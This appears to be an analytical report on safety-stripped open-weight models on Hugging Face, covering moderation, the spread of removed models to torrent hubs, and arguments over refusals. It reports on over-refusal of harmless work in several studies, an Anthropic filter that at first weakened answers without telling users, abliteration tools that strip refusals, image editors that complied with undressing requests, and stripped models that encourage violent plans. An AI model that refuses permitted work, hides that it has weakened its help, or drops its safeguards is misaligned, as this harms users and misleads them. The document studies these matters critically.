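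The second reason applies just as well to Biden. The first depends on an unusual licence, which Gorwa and Veale traced to a voice-conversion project that prohibits all religious and political activities. They point out that satire of a head of state is legitimate expression in many countries. They found a partly redacted removal request for one of the Xi models, but none for another that had Winnie the Pooh in its name (a common way of mocking Xi). In 2021, GitHub had received requests to remove similar software on the grounds that it broke Chinese law, and apparently refused to take it down worldwide.

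404 Media noted that Hugging Face had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China was blocking the site. It is only a guess that the company was trying to please the Chinese government. Someone may have complained about Xi and not about Biden, and a system that depends on complaints will produce this kind of inconsistency even if the staff have no political motive.

The case also matters for uncensored models because Hugging Face was enforcing a licence. Its 2023 policy let it remove anything that violated "an applicable License", and it used this power with no sign that the software's owner had asked it to. Some developers already put conduct rules in their licences; Falcon 180B's, for example, forbids using the model to harm living beings. A developer who objected to safety-stripped versions of its model could presumably forbid those too and ask the hub to remove them.

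Sexual images of real people are a clearer test, because Hugging Face clearly bans them. On Hugging Face, 404 Media counted about 5,000 models of real people that Civitai had banned. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. A moderator could have identified their purpose from the filenames without running them.

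The disappearance of Triangle104, one of the three big repackagers, is harder to interpret. Triangle104's profile page, in *Personal Merges*, was still up in March 2026. Hugging Face or the owner may have closed the account since then. The page listed copies of ordinary models from Meta, Microsoft and IBM alongside role-play models. If Hugging Face closed the account, it also removed a good deal of harmless material, which is a drawback of targeting the few accounts that supply most of the copies.

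### The AI Forensics audit

The most systematic evidence on enforcement comes from a study by AI Forensics, a European research group. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examines how Hugging Face applies its ban on sexual images made without consent, mainly by looking at Spaces, Hugging Face's demonstration apps.

In June 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3% had any check on outputs, and none checked users' inputs. The researchers then tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, and seven complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain instruction to undress that person, with no attempt at a jailbreak.

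Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, wrongly summarised the result as applying to most of the site's models. Results from nine prominent image editors are very weak evidence about 2.9 million models, most of which the researchers never looked at. The 3% figure covers only the checks that a Space's author had written into the code, so it would miss a filter inside the model or one that Hugging Face ran separately, though the test of the nine models suggests that filters inside the leading ones had little effect.

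Bouchaud and Semenzin also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message to everyone. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise someone in the picture. The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. This seems doubtful, because users who got only errors may have tried again in different words, and the researchers kept no account data that would have let them spot this. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

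AI Forensics sent Hugging Face the findings of *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) before publication and says it incorporated some of the company's feedback. The report doesn't include a reply from the company or show which passages changed. On 5 August the group added an update describing a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images. If the prototype works as described, Hugging Face could check Spaces without waiting for somebody to report them.

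Some of these image editors may never have refused anything, so they aren't necessarily safety-stripped. But Spaces are among the easiest things for Hugging Face to police, because they are popular, they run on its own computers, and a clear rule already covers them. A rule against stripped language models would cover about 12,000 repositories that people mostly download and run elsewhere, and the audit gives little reason to expect Hugging Face to enforce it thoroughly.

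### The Nvidia purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face and promised to keep the site open. Stokel-Walker, writing in November, calls this a purchase, but it isn't clear that the deal has closed. He thinks the deal makes the handling of uncensored models "even more of an issue".

The agreement hadn't produced any new written rule by 21 October, when ConductAtlas captured the same policy as before. The promise of openness doesn't rule out restrictions, because a site can be open to every developer and still refuse particular models. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it gains from a large and active hub. But it is also a much bigger company than Hugging Face, with more to lose if a government or a large customer objects to something on the site.

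## Where does a model go after a hub removes it?

A model that a hub removes usually turns up under another account or on another hub, and everyone who has already downloaded it keeps a copy. Removal rarely stops a determined person from getting a model, but it makes the model harder to find and install, which matters if most people use whatever is easiest to get. In 2026 several projects began sharing models peer to peer so that no single company could take them down, but these projects still depend heavily on Hugging Face.

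After a hub removes a model, users can sometimes find a substitute on the same site. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a bluntly titled model marketed for cyberattacks, an abliterated GLM-5.3 from an account called Audnai. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account described its own GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity.

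### The Civitai models

The best-documented case of removed models moving elsewhere involves image models. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Users had already started organising an archive on Discord, a chat service. They copied the models to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that uploaded them in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, mostly of female celebrities.

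The archivists seem to have tried to hide what the models were for. They gave the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity found nothing. Users had to go to a separate website, which matched each deleted Civitai model to its new location and showed sample pictures. Moderators had very little to judge, because the Hugging Face pages had no descriptive names or sample pictures.

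Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The copies 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of that number. This is a rough minimum for how many survived, because the archivists were still uploading and other copies may exist on private computers. Still, it suggests that a large, organised effort had not recreated the old collection on a new site.

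Hugging Face could probably have found many of the copies itself. Wagner and Cetinic's list included each model's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which stays the same if someone renames the file. Hugging Face records hashes too, so it could have compared them. Matching hashes would miss any file that someone had altered, even slightly. The company didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

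### The LLaMA leak

Developers have little control over a sought-after model once it gets out, as an earlier case shows. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers instead of from a central site. Meta had GitHub take down a program that fetched the leaked files, but by then the weights had spread too widely to recover.

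Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller LLaMA models on laptops, and converted copies had appeared on Hugging Face. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the leak had happened. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence.

Meta hadn't given LLaMA refusal training, so it wasn't a safety-stripped model. It was also in unusually high demand because the public couldn't download anything else as good. A typical abliterated model has hundreds of close substitutes, so fewer people would bother to save it. The LLaMA weights leaked by torrent, but much of their popularity came from software and converted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and both sites could remove what they hosted.

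### Why copies persist

A model becomes harder to remove once people have downloaded it, because any of them can upload their copy under a new name.

Other accounts then repackage it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and each copy has its own page, usually under an account unconnected to the maker. Besides the three largest repackagers, there are groups such as mlx-community, whose roughly 4,000 members convert models for Apple computers. These copies stay up if the hub deletes the original page. Searching for the original's hash won't find them, because compression changes the file. The hub has to work out which models descend from which, and it relies on uploaders to say so.

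Different formats suit different programs, which also helps a model spread beyond its first hub. Once somebody adds it to Ollama's library, Hugging Face has no control over that copy. On Ollama, the account huihui-ai offers abliterated versions of Llama 3.3, with 31,800 downloads, and Google's Gemma 4, with 26,900. To remove a model completely, several companies would have to agree to delete it and each find its own copies.

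Small models are also easier to keep and use after a hub removes them. About 41% of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good laptop and store on a cheap memory stick.

The last stage is peer-to-peer sharing. A torrent describes a file and divides it into pieces, and people who have the pieces send them to people who don't, which is called seeding. A website called a tracker puts these people in touch but doesn't hold the file. If the tracker closes, someone can set up another with the same description, and the same people can keep sharing. But once nobody is seeding the file, it can't be downloaded, even if the link still exists.

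10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". Its main example is Triangle104, the repackager whose account disappeared. 10a Labs says the account's models persist elsewhere but doesn't report checking for them. These models were already compressed copies, which other repackagers have less reason to copy again. Most of the originals were presumably still available, so others could have made new compressed copies, but that would show that the removed copies were easy to replace, not that they survived. Nobody seems to have tracked a sample of removed language models to see how many came back, and how soon.

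### The alternatives that appeared in 2026

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion gave people who share models a new reason to look elsewhere. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised openness, but that didn't reassure everyone. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives* describes people promoting two torrent sites, HuggingBay and Llama Garden, because they feared the new owner might censor models or remove sexual ones.

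The most ambitious project is Pirate Face, which aims to turn every open model into a torrent. Its page *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links that "can never be taken down" and more than 669,000 eligible models. Models added in autumn 2026 included at least one made with Heretic. But most of the collection is ordinary models, and very few people seem to be seeding even the popular ones. This is based on unlabeled figures beside each model, which appear to be the numbers of seeders and Hugging Face downloads.

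| Model | Size | Apparent seeders on Pirate Face | Apparent downloads from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 252 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 7.3 million |
| Unlimited-OCR | 6.7 GB | 7 | 2.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 497,000 |

The two columns measure different things, since one seeder can serve many downloads. People also have little reason to seed a model while Hugging Face still offers it, and Pirate Face fetches files from Hugging Face when it can. More people might seed a model after it is removed. But a single seeder with a fast home connection, uploading at 100 megabits a second, would need about 17 hours to send DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to one person. The biggest models, which are also the most capable, are the least suited to this kind of sharing.

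LibreAGI is much smaller and focuses more on stripped models. Park (2026), in a post titled *LibreAGI* on the Korean PyTorch forum, counted 33 items in the site's public catalogue on 30 November, 23 of them abliterated. People join by application or invitation. Members earn credit for seeding, at four times the usual rate when they have the only copy. The whole catalogue is 936 gigabytes, so one member could keep all of it on an ordinary external drive. Outsiders can't see how many members hold each model, or who runs the site.

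The catalogue was only a backup when Park checked it. All 30 Hugging Face repositories that its items came from were still online on 1 December, and none was gated. Anyone could get the same files from Hugging Face without applying to join anything.

Both sites also require new models to be on Hugging Face. LibreAGI accepts a model only if its files exactly match a public repository there, and Pirate Face requires a new submission to be there already. They can copy a model before Hugging Face removes it, but under the current rules a member can't submit it afterwards, even with the only surviving copy. A hub that removed a model within days of its upload would often do so before either site had copied it, but after a year it would probably be too late. Pirate Face plans, however, to let people publish directly.

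LibreAGI takes only models under two permissive licences or Alibaba's Qwen licence, so derivatives of Meta's Llama models, which have their own licence, don't qualify. Pirate Face's list of trending models is limited to the same two permissive licences.

HuggingSocial goes further than either site by putting the list of models, their descriptions, and users' comments and votes on a peer-to-peer network, so that no company owns the hub. Its developers announced it within days of publishing the code, and it is too new to say whether anyone will use it.

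### Heretic's contingency plans

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, doesn't think stripped models are safe from removal. In a discussion with the project's users, Weidmann graded how well the project would survive the loss of its suppliers and marked access to models red. "Everything is centered on Hugging Face", Weidmann wrote, although a few people had uploaded Heretic models to ModelScope by hand. Weidmann also marked the project's chat red because it depended on GitHub and Discord. Only Weidmann could change the main code.

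Weidmann was partly appealing for help and so had a reason to make the danger sound serious. But the appeal is evidence that removal achieves something, because someone who knows this community well expected to lose a lot if one company changed its mind.

Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, apparently an automatic summary of a Reddit post, reports that the Heretic project deleted its derivatives of Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. The notice affected only repositories that the project controlled, not other people's abliterated Llama models. According to the summary, the project was also working on ways to offer its models without relying on any single provider.

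The Heretic project has made more progress preserving its tool than the models made with it. The code is also hosted on Codeberg, a German site, and the project has put its official releases on a peer-to-peer network. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so preserving it takes little storage. If a hub removed every Heretic model, the program would still be available to anyone who wanted to make new ones.

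### How much harder is a removed model to get?

A copy of a removed model will nearly always exist somewhere, which is usually what people mean when they call removal futile. But the existence of a copy is little indication of how many people will use it.

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted 1.7 billion downloads from the site, using a stricter measure than the site's own totals. Nothing in the peer-to-peer projects suggests an audience close to that size. The best test would be to compare downloads before and after displacement, but none of the displacement cases includes those figures, so the size of the drop in downloads is unknown.

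Search probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who browses Hugging Face for a model that doesn't refuse will see thousands. The Civitai models were on the same site, but users had to know that the archive existed to make use of them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point in Stokel-Walker's article, saying that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everybody is different.

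Ease of installation matters too, especially to developers, whose projects using these models multiplied as Ollama's library grew. 10a Labs argues that a model is not, in practice, available to developers on a large scale until someone has compressed it and copied it to a convenient library. If so, removal from Ollama's library would reduce a model's use more than the loss of one of several Hugging Face pages. Pirate Face has promised to let existing programs download models from it automatically, but this doesn't work yet.

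File safety differs less than one might expect. Both Pirate Face and LibreAGI publish hashes so that users can confirm their file matches the one on Hugging Face, and Park found that all 33 of LibreAGI's entries matched. Checking the hash detects tampering between Hugging Face and the user, but if the original contained malware, an exact copy will too. Some model file formats can run code when opened, and LibreAGI marks those files for its members.

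Hugging Face has also hosted malware. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May on a repository that impersonated an OpenAI project and installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It reached the top of the trending list, and its counter showed about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Criminals can inflate such counters, so the number of victims may be far lower. The trending list helped the malware spread, but Hugging Face could take the repository down for everyone at once, whereas removing a torrent would require each person who holds the file to delete it.

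### What bans on social platforms suggest

Researchers have studied displacement much more carefully on social media. In 2015 Reddit closed several abusive forums, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) examined more than 100 million posts and comments. They listed hateful words typical of the two forums, then compared the forums' users with similar Reddit users before and after the ban. The banned forums' users left Reddit at a higher rate than the comparison group. Those who stayed cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

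That study measured what happened on Reddit, so it can't show whether the people who left became worse somewhere else. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities from Reddit to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But the Trump supporters' language became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation, which didn't clearly happen with the other group.

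Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*. They matched users whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended with accounts on Gab, a site with much looser rules. On Gab, these users posted more and their posts were more toxic, but their potential audience was smaller.

If model hubs worked the same way, removal would leave a much smaller but more committed group of users. The effect on newcomers seems likely to carry over, because someone who is just curious about uncensored models, or annoyed by a refusal, is unlikely to apply to join a private tracker. Makers might also lose motivation, since they would have fewer downloads, less feedback and no obvious place to take requests.

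But a downloaded model, unlike a forum, is useful without other people, so a user can keep running it alone for years. One person can also run a model for thousands of customers who never visit a hub, as Venice.ai and similar companies do. The social media studies therefore probably overstate how much removal would reduce the use of models already in circulation. They are a better guide to new models, which each need to find an audience. Models become outdated quickly, so over a few years a hub's treatment of new uploads may matter more than the old models people have saved.

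### Places with nobody to complain to

Displacement can also leave the people a model might harm with less recourse. Hugging Face handles complaints badly in some cases, but it has staff, a reporting system and the power to remove a file. Many of the alternatives have weaker means of handling complaints. LibreAGI's staff have some control because they approve each upload, but the site doesn't name anyone responsible for it. An early commenter on HuggingSocial asked how it would deal with models that produce sexual images of children. Another replied that whoever hosts the files must moderate them. On a peer-to-peer network, that could mean each user has to do so separately.

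The Civitai case shows that a victim can be worse off even when a model moves to a hub that accepts complaints. A woman could at least have searched Civitai for models of herself, but the same search on Hugging Face would have found nothing to report because the archivists had hidden her name. She would have had to find the archivists' own website first to reach the page.

This is a strong reason to look for copies after a removal, and for hubs to share hashes of models that depict real people. It is a weaker reason to keep hosting such models, because a complaint procedure does little for a victim if the hub always keeps the model. For general-purpose stripped models the loss is smaller, because few people would have complained anyway. Someone who receives a scam message, for example, usually can't tell which model wrote it. Researchers would lose more, since most of what they know about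 stripped models comes from public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub. A private tracker publishes much less. 10a Labs has also already found 110 projects that connect uncensored models to Telegram, where users can talk to a model without knowing which one it is.

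## Is a model's refusal a form of censorship?

When one company's model refuses a request, that usually isn't censorship, because the user can ask a different model or look the answer up. A refusal comes closer to censorship when a government dictates what a model can't discuss, or when every good model refuses the same thing. People who make uncensored models say both already happen. Their arguments make a good case for letting people alter the models they download, but a weaker case that Hugging Face has to host the altered versions.

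### Hartford's essay

The best-known defence of these models is *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models. 404 Media described him as a former Microsoft software engineer and reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was supporting his work with a grant.

Open models in 2023 mostly learned to answer questions from examples that ChatGPT had written. They therefore copied ChatGPT's refusals and, Hartford argued, its outlook, which he described as broadly American with "a liberal and progressive political bias". He gave four reasons for removing both.

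Hartford's first reason is cultural and political plurality. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that nobody has shown OpenAI's values are right for everybody. This supports having many models with different limits rather than models with none. A church that wanted its own model would presumably want it to decline some requests. Hartford also deleted "biased" answers from the training examples along with the refusals, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how he could recognise bias without adding his own.

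Another reason is that refusals block legitimate uses. Novelists write about murder and torture, adults enjoy erotic role-play, and people can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one.

The third is ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford wrote, comparing a model to a toaster, a car and a knife. This argument works well against refusals that protect users from themselves, such as a refusal to discuss the risks of a drug. It works less well against refusals that protect other people, because owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to harm others with it. Hartford accepts this and tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output. He would punish misuse rather than restrict the tool, as most countries do with kitchen knives. But that depends on catching the people who misuse it, and a scammer working from another country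 with a private copy of a model is hard to catch.

Hartford's last reason is that other people need a model to build on. He wanted groups to start with a model that follows instructions but has no limits, then add their own, which he called "composable alignment". Abliteration.ai, for example, does something like this by selling stripped models that still won't write sexual material about children. However, a group that accepts a stock model's existing limits can add its own without removing them.

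In the essay, Hartford conceded that OpenAI's limits were "actually pretty good" for general purposes and that public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions. He later asked GPT-4 to argue against him and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He found some validity on both sides but judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

His premise that makers of uncensored models are dealing only with American values is out of date. About half of new uncensored models are now built on Chinese models.

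### The argument from concentrated power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, is more concerned with who makes the rules. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that unrestricted models "will lock in power structures forever" if only the powerful have them.

Some academics share the first concern. *Well-Intentioned but Dangerous* (2026), a podcast page from the German research centre MCML, summarises a paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann. They argue that a few AI companies and governments control what models may say, and that the mechanisms for blocking harmful content also work for censorship.

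Access to less restricted models is already unequal. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 publicly. Armed forces can also remove refusals themselves. Yuin Labs' *Termites* gives a secondhand account of a paper on military AI in which researchers used Heretic to reduce refusals in EdgeRunner 20B, a military model, because they were "detrimental to the mission". The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points.

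But a model hub can do little about the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody outside Anthropic can abliterate a model they can't download, and stripping a weaker open-weight model won't make it as capable as Mythos 5. NPR cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If Weidmann is right about power, his argument supports releasing better open-weight models more than it supports hosting stripped ones.

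The censorship argument has some merit when applied to open-weight models. If hubs banned safety-stripped models, large organisations and skilled hobbyists would make their own, and people without the skill or hardware would go without. But some of those people would be criminals, and Weidmann does not explain how to weigh their access against everyone else's.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

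The case against refusals also depends on how often models refuse requests they should answer. They seem to refuse ordinary medical questions rarely. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, 0.44%, with most of its refusals in Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

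Models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests look suspicious. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models thousands of prompts from public tests and counted a reply as a refusal only when two other models agreed that it was one. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of 250 safe prompts with alarming words. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set of 1,187 harmless prompts. These figures exclude prompts that a company's filter stopped before the model could reply. For Claude Opus 5, the filter stopped another 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts.

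Refusals can affect specialists much more. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each with three versions: one using an ordinary human protein, one using a protein from a more worrying organism, and one using a protein from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. A typical harmless task asked for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein that many cancer drugs target. The researchers ran every prompt five times on 19 models in May 2026, and three other models classified most of the answers.

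| Model | Weights public? | Refused: human protein | Refused: dangerous pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Yes | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Three other Claude models refused about a third of the harmless tasks, and the 13 models below them in the ranking refused 6% or less. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same stated reason, so Weidener and colleagues think they reflect both the models and any filters the company puts around them. Anthropic writes in its documentation for Fable 5.1 that its filters will keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.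 Security professionals run into similar refusals.

These results are a good reason to complain about closed models but a weaker argument for stripped ones. A biologist whose request Claude refuses can use the stock version of GLM-5 or DeepSeek, which hardly ever refused the harmless tasks. Kimi K2.6 is the exception among the open-weight models, but the researchers tested it through an online service that may have had its own filter.

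Developers can also reduce needless refusals without removing the rest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training its open-weight model, Beam, on harmless, borderline and harmful requests together. The company tested Beam on conversations written by people, about half of which tried to trick the model. Beam answered 81.5% of the harmless requests and turned down or redirected 88.9% of the harmful ones. One stage of training made it better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. An early version of a larger model with the same safety training made about half as many needless refusals but also let slightly more harmful requests through.

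### Unjust rules

All of these tests count a refusal as wrong only if the request was harmless. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied refusals to help people break rules, which are closer to what people usually mean by censorship. They had a model write 1,290 requests for such help. In most of them, the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or the user had a good reason to break it. In one, the user was a journalist under an authoritarian government, and others concerned landlords, employers and housing associations. For comparison, some requests were about fair rules.

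Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models declined 75.4% of requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience, including by offering sympathy or suggesting a lawyer without giving the help the user wanted. They declined 59.6% of the requests that required no dangerous knowledge to answer. In more than half of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule was legitimate but still declined.

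The study supports Hartford's complaint about refusals, but not his solution. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to get around bad rules, the most of any model tested, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok was more permissive without being more discerning. A fully stripped model would go further in the same direction, helping the journalist but also helping a landlord evade a rule that protects tenants.

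### R1 1776

Removing refusals is easiest to defend when a government was responsible for them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that this could make the model less useful in other countries. In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model to discuss these subjects and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence.

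eWeek reports that experts working for Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that the model might censor. The company then collected prompts on those subjects and trained the model to answer them more openly. One prompt asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese retaliation against American companies.

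Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive. Perplexity also found that the model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. It calls the new answers "unbiased", but it is harder to show that answers are unbiased than that they are less evasive. The company chose the 300 subjects and the new answers, so in a sense its editorial choices replaced the earlier ones.

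R1 1776 is a safety-stripped model, but it differs from a typical abliterated model. The refusals Perplexity removed reflected a government's political interests, and few people outside China would say they protected anyone. They concerned facts and opinions that are freely available in most countries, and a user can't do much harm by learning about Taiwan's status. Perplexity also targeted particular subjects, whereas abliteration usually removes refusals to discuss Taiwan along with refusals to help with a nerve agent.

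The last difference matters most for a hub. A rule against removing refusals would also apply to R1 1776, which a Chinese regulator might well call unsafe. To keep R1 1776 and remove other stripped models, Hugging Face would have to decide which refusals deserve protection. Weidmann doesn't want a few companies to make that kind of judgement about content.

### When users can choose another model

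Most people would not call a newspaper a censor for rejecting an article that its author can publish elsewhere. The same goes for a chatbot that refuses a request, as long as the user has a real alternative. Users have excellent alternatives for the harmless biology tasks, because refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from zero to over 90% across models. The alternatives are worse for help with unjust rules, since every model family that Pattison and colleagues tested declined a large share of those requests. The user can still search the web or ask another person, though the researchers warn that fewer people may post such advice in public if everyone asks chatbots instead.

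To choose another model, users also need to know when the one they are using limits its help. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 about such a limit. Anthropic had restricted the model's help with building advanced language models because it worried about AI speeding up its own development. At first, users got weaker answers without any notice. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic acknowledged the "wrong tradeoff" within two days and began telling users when it had sent a request to an older model. The filter was no less strict, but users could now see it and use another model instead.

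An open refusal is a smaller threat to free expression than a slanted or deliberately weakened answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered a question about share prices with China's position on Taiwan, which was worse than refusing. Abliteration doesn't necessarily fix this, because a model that no longer refuses can still give the answer its developer trained it to give.

### Answering and encouraging

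Hartford's toaster analogy and Weidmann's comparison of AI to a search engine both depend on the assumption that a model only does what the user asks. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, disagrees. He told NPR he worries more that abliterated models can egg users on. Some keep the "bubbly persona" of an ordinary chatbot, he said, and will praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He fears the effect on someone with no other social contact.

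Unlike a search engine, an uncensored chatbot can compliment people on their requests. This fits how abliteration works. Developers train chatbots to be friendly and eager as well as to refuse, and abliteration removes the refusals but leaves the eagerness.

Weidmann answers that models are tools, and that criminals use them as they use other tools. This addresses users who already know what they want, but not Hunter's lonely user, whose intentions might change during the conversation. However, Hunter was describing what he had seen in demonstrations, and NPR doesn't report how often stripped models encourage violence or whether anyone has acted on that encouragement. Some parents also accuse ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Free countries allow many books and speeches that encourage people to do terrible things, but a book doesn't adapt to one reader for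 hours at a time, as a chatbot can.

### Are weights speech?

If weights are a form of speech, the US Constitution's First Amendment limits how the government can restrict them. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled in favour of a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. The panel said its ruling didn't cover all software. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but never did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court sided with a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, holding that the First Amendment protects source code.

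Code can be protected as speech and still be regulated. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it or linking to it. It reasoned that the law behind the order targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed, and such laws are easier for the government to defend.

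Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what their author thinks, and a training algorithm sets most of them. Researchers do learn from studying weights, and a maker who publishes an abliterated model may want to make a point about refusals, so weights involve some expression. But a law against stripped models would probably target what they do, as the law in *Corley* targeted what a program did.

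But the DVD program unlocked films, whereas a language model produces text. A law that banned a model because of the text it might write could be a law about words, especially if it singled out particular subjects. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide said she wasn't ready to decide that a chatbot's output was speech.

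R1 1776's whole purpose is political discussion, so a ban on it would be much harder to defend than a ban on a model that gives working instructions for a weapon. For general-purpose safety-stripped models, the code cases give the government's opponents a serious argument, but not a certain win.

### What a private hub owes its users

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies such as Hugging Face. If weights are speech, Hugging Face has a defence against a law that orders it to remove models, but the same argument doesn't help an uploader whose model the company chooses to remove.

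A right to own something also doesn't usually oblige anyone to supply it. People may own books that no local shop stocks. Hartford's ownership argument covers the copy on his own computer, and he can make that copy himself. Weidmann seems to accept this in practice, since he is preparing for Hugging Face to take abliterated models down.

Hugging Face has free-speech interests of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in its feeds, so a law that forces it to carry other posts may be unconstitutional. The ruling dealt mainly with feeds like Facebook's and did not settle how this reasoning applies to other services. Hugging Face's trending list resembles a feed, but the company would have a harder time arguing that it expresses its views by storing three million files.

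The best argument that Hugging Face censors a model by removing it is the hub's size. A model's maker loses very little when a small hub rejects it, but removal from Hugging Face takes the model out of the place where most people look. US law has occasionally forced a dominant carrier to accept other people's material. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, partly because a cable company controlled what reached its subscribers' homes. Hugging Face doesn't have that control, because its users can download the same file from Ollama or a torrent if they know it exists.

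A duty to carry every model would also be a strange remedy for concentrated power, since it would move the decision from Hugging Face to whichever government wrote the law. It makes more sense to expect a dominant hub to publish its rule on safety-stripped models, apply it evenly and explain each removal. Hugging Face currently has no such rule.

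## What do researchers and security defenders need refusal-free models for?

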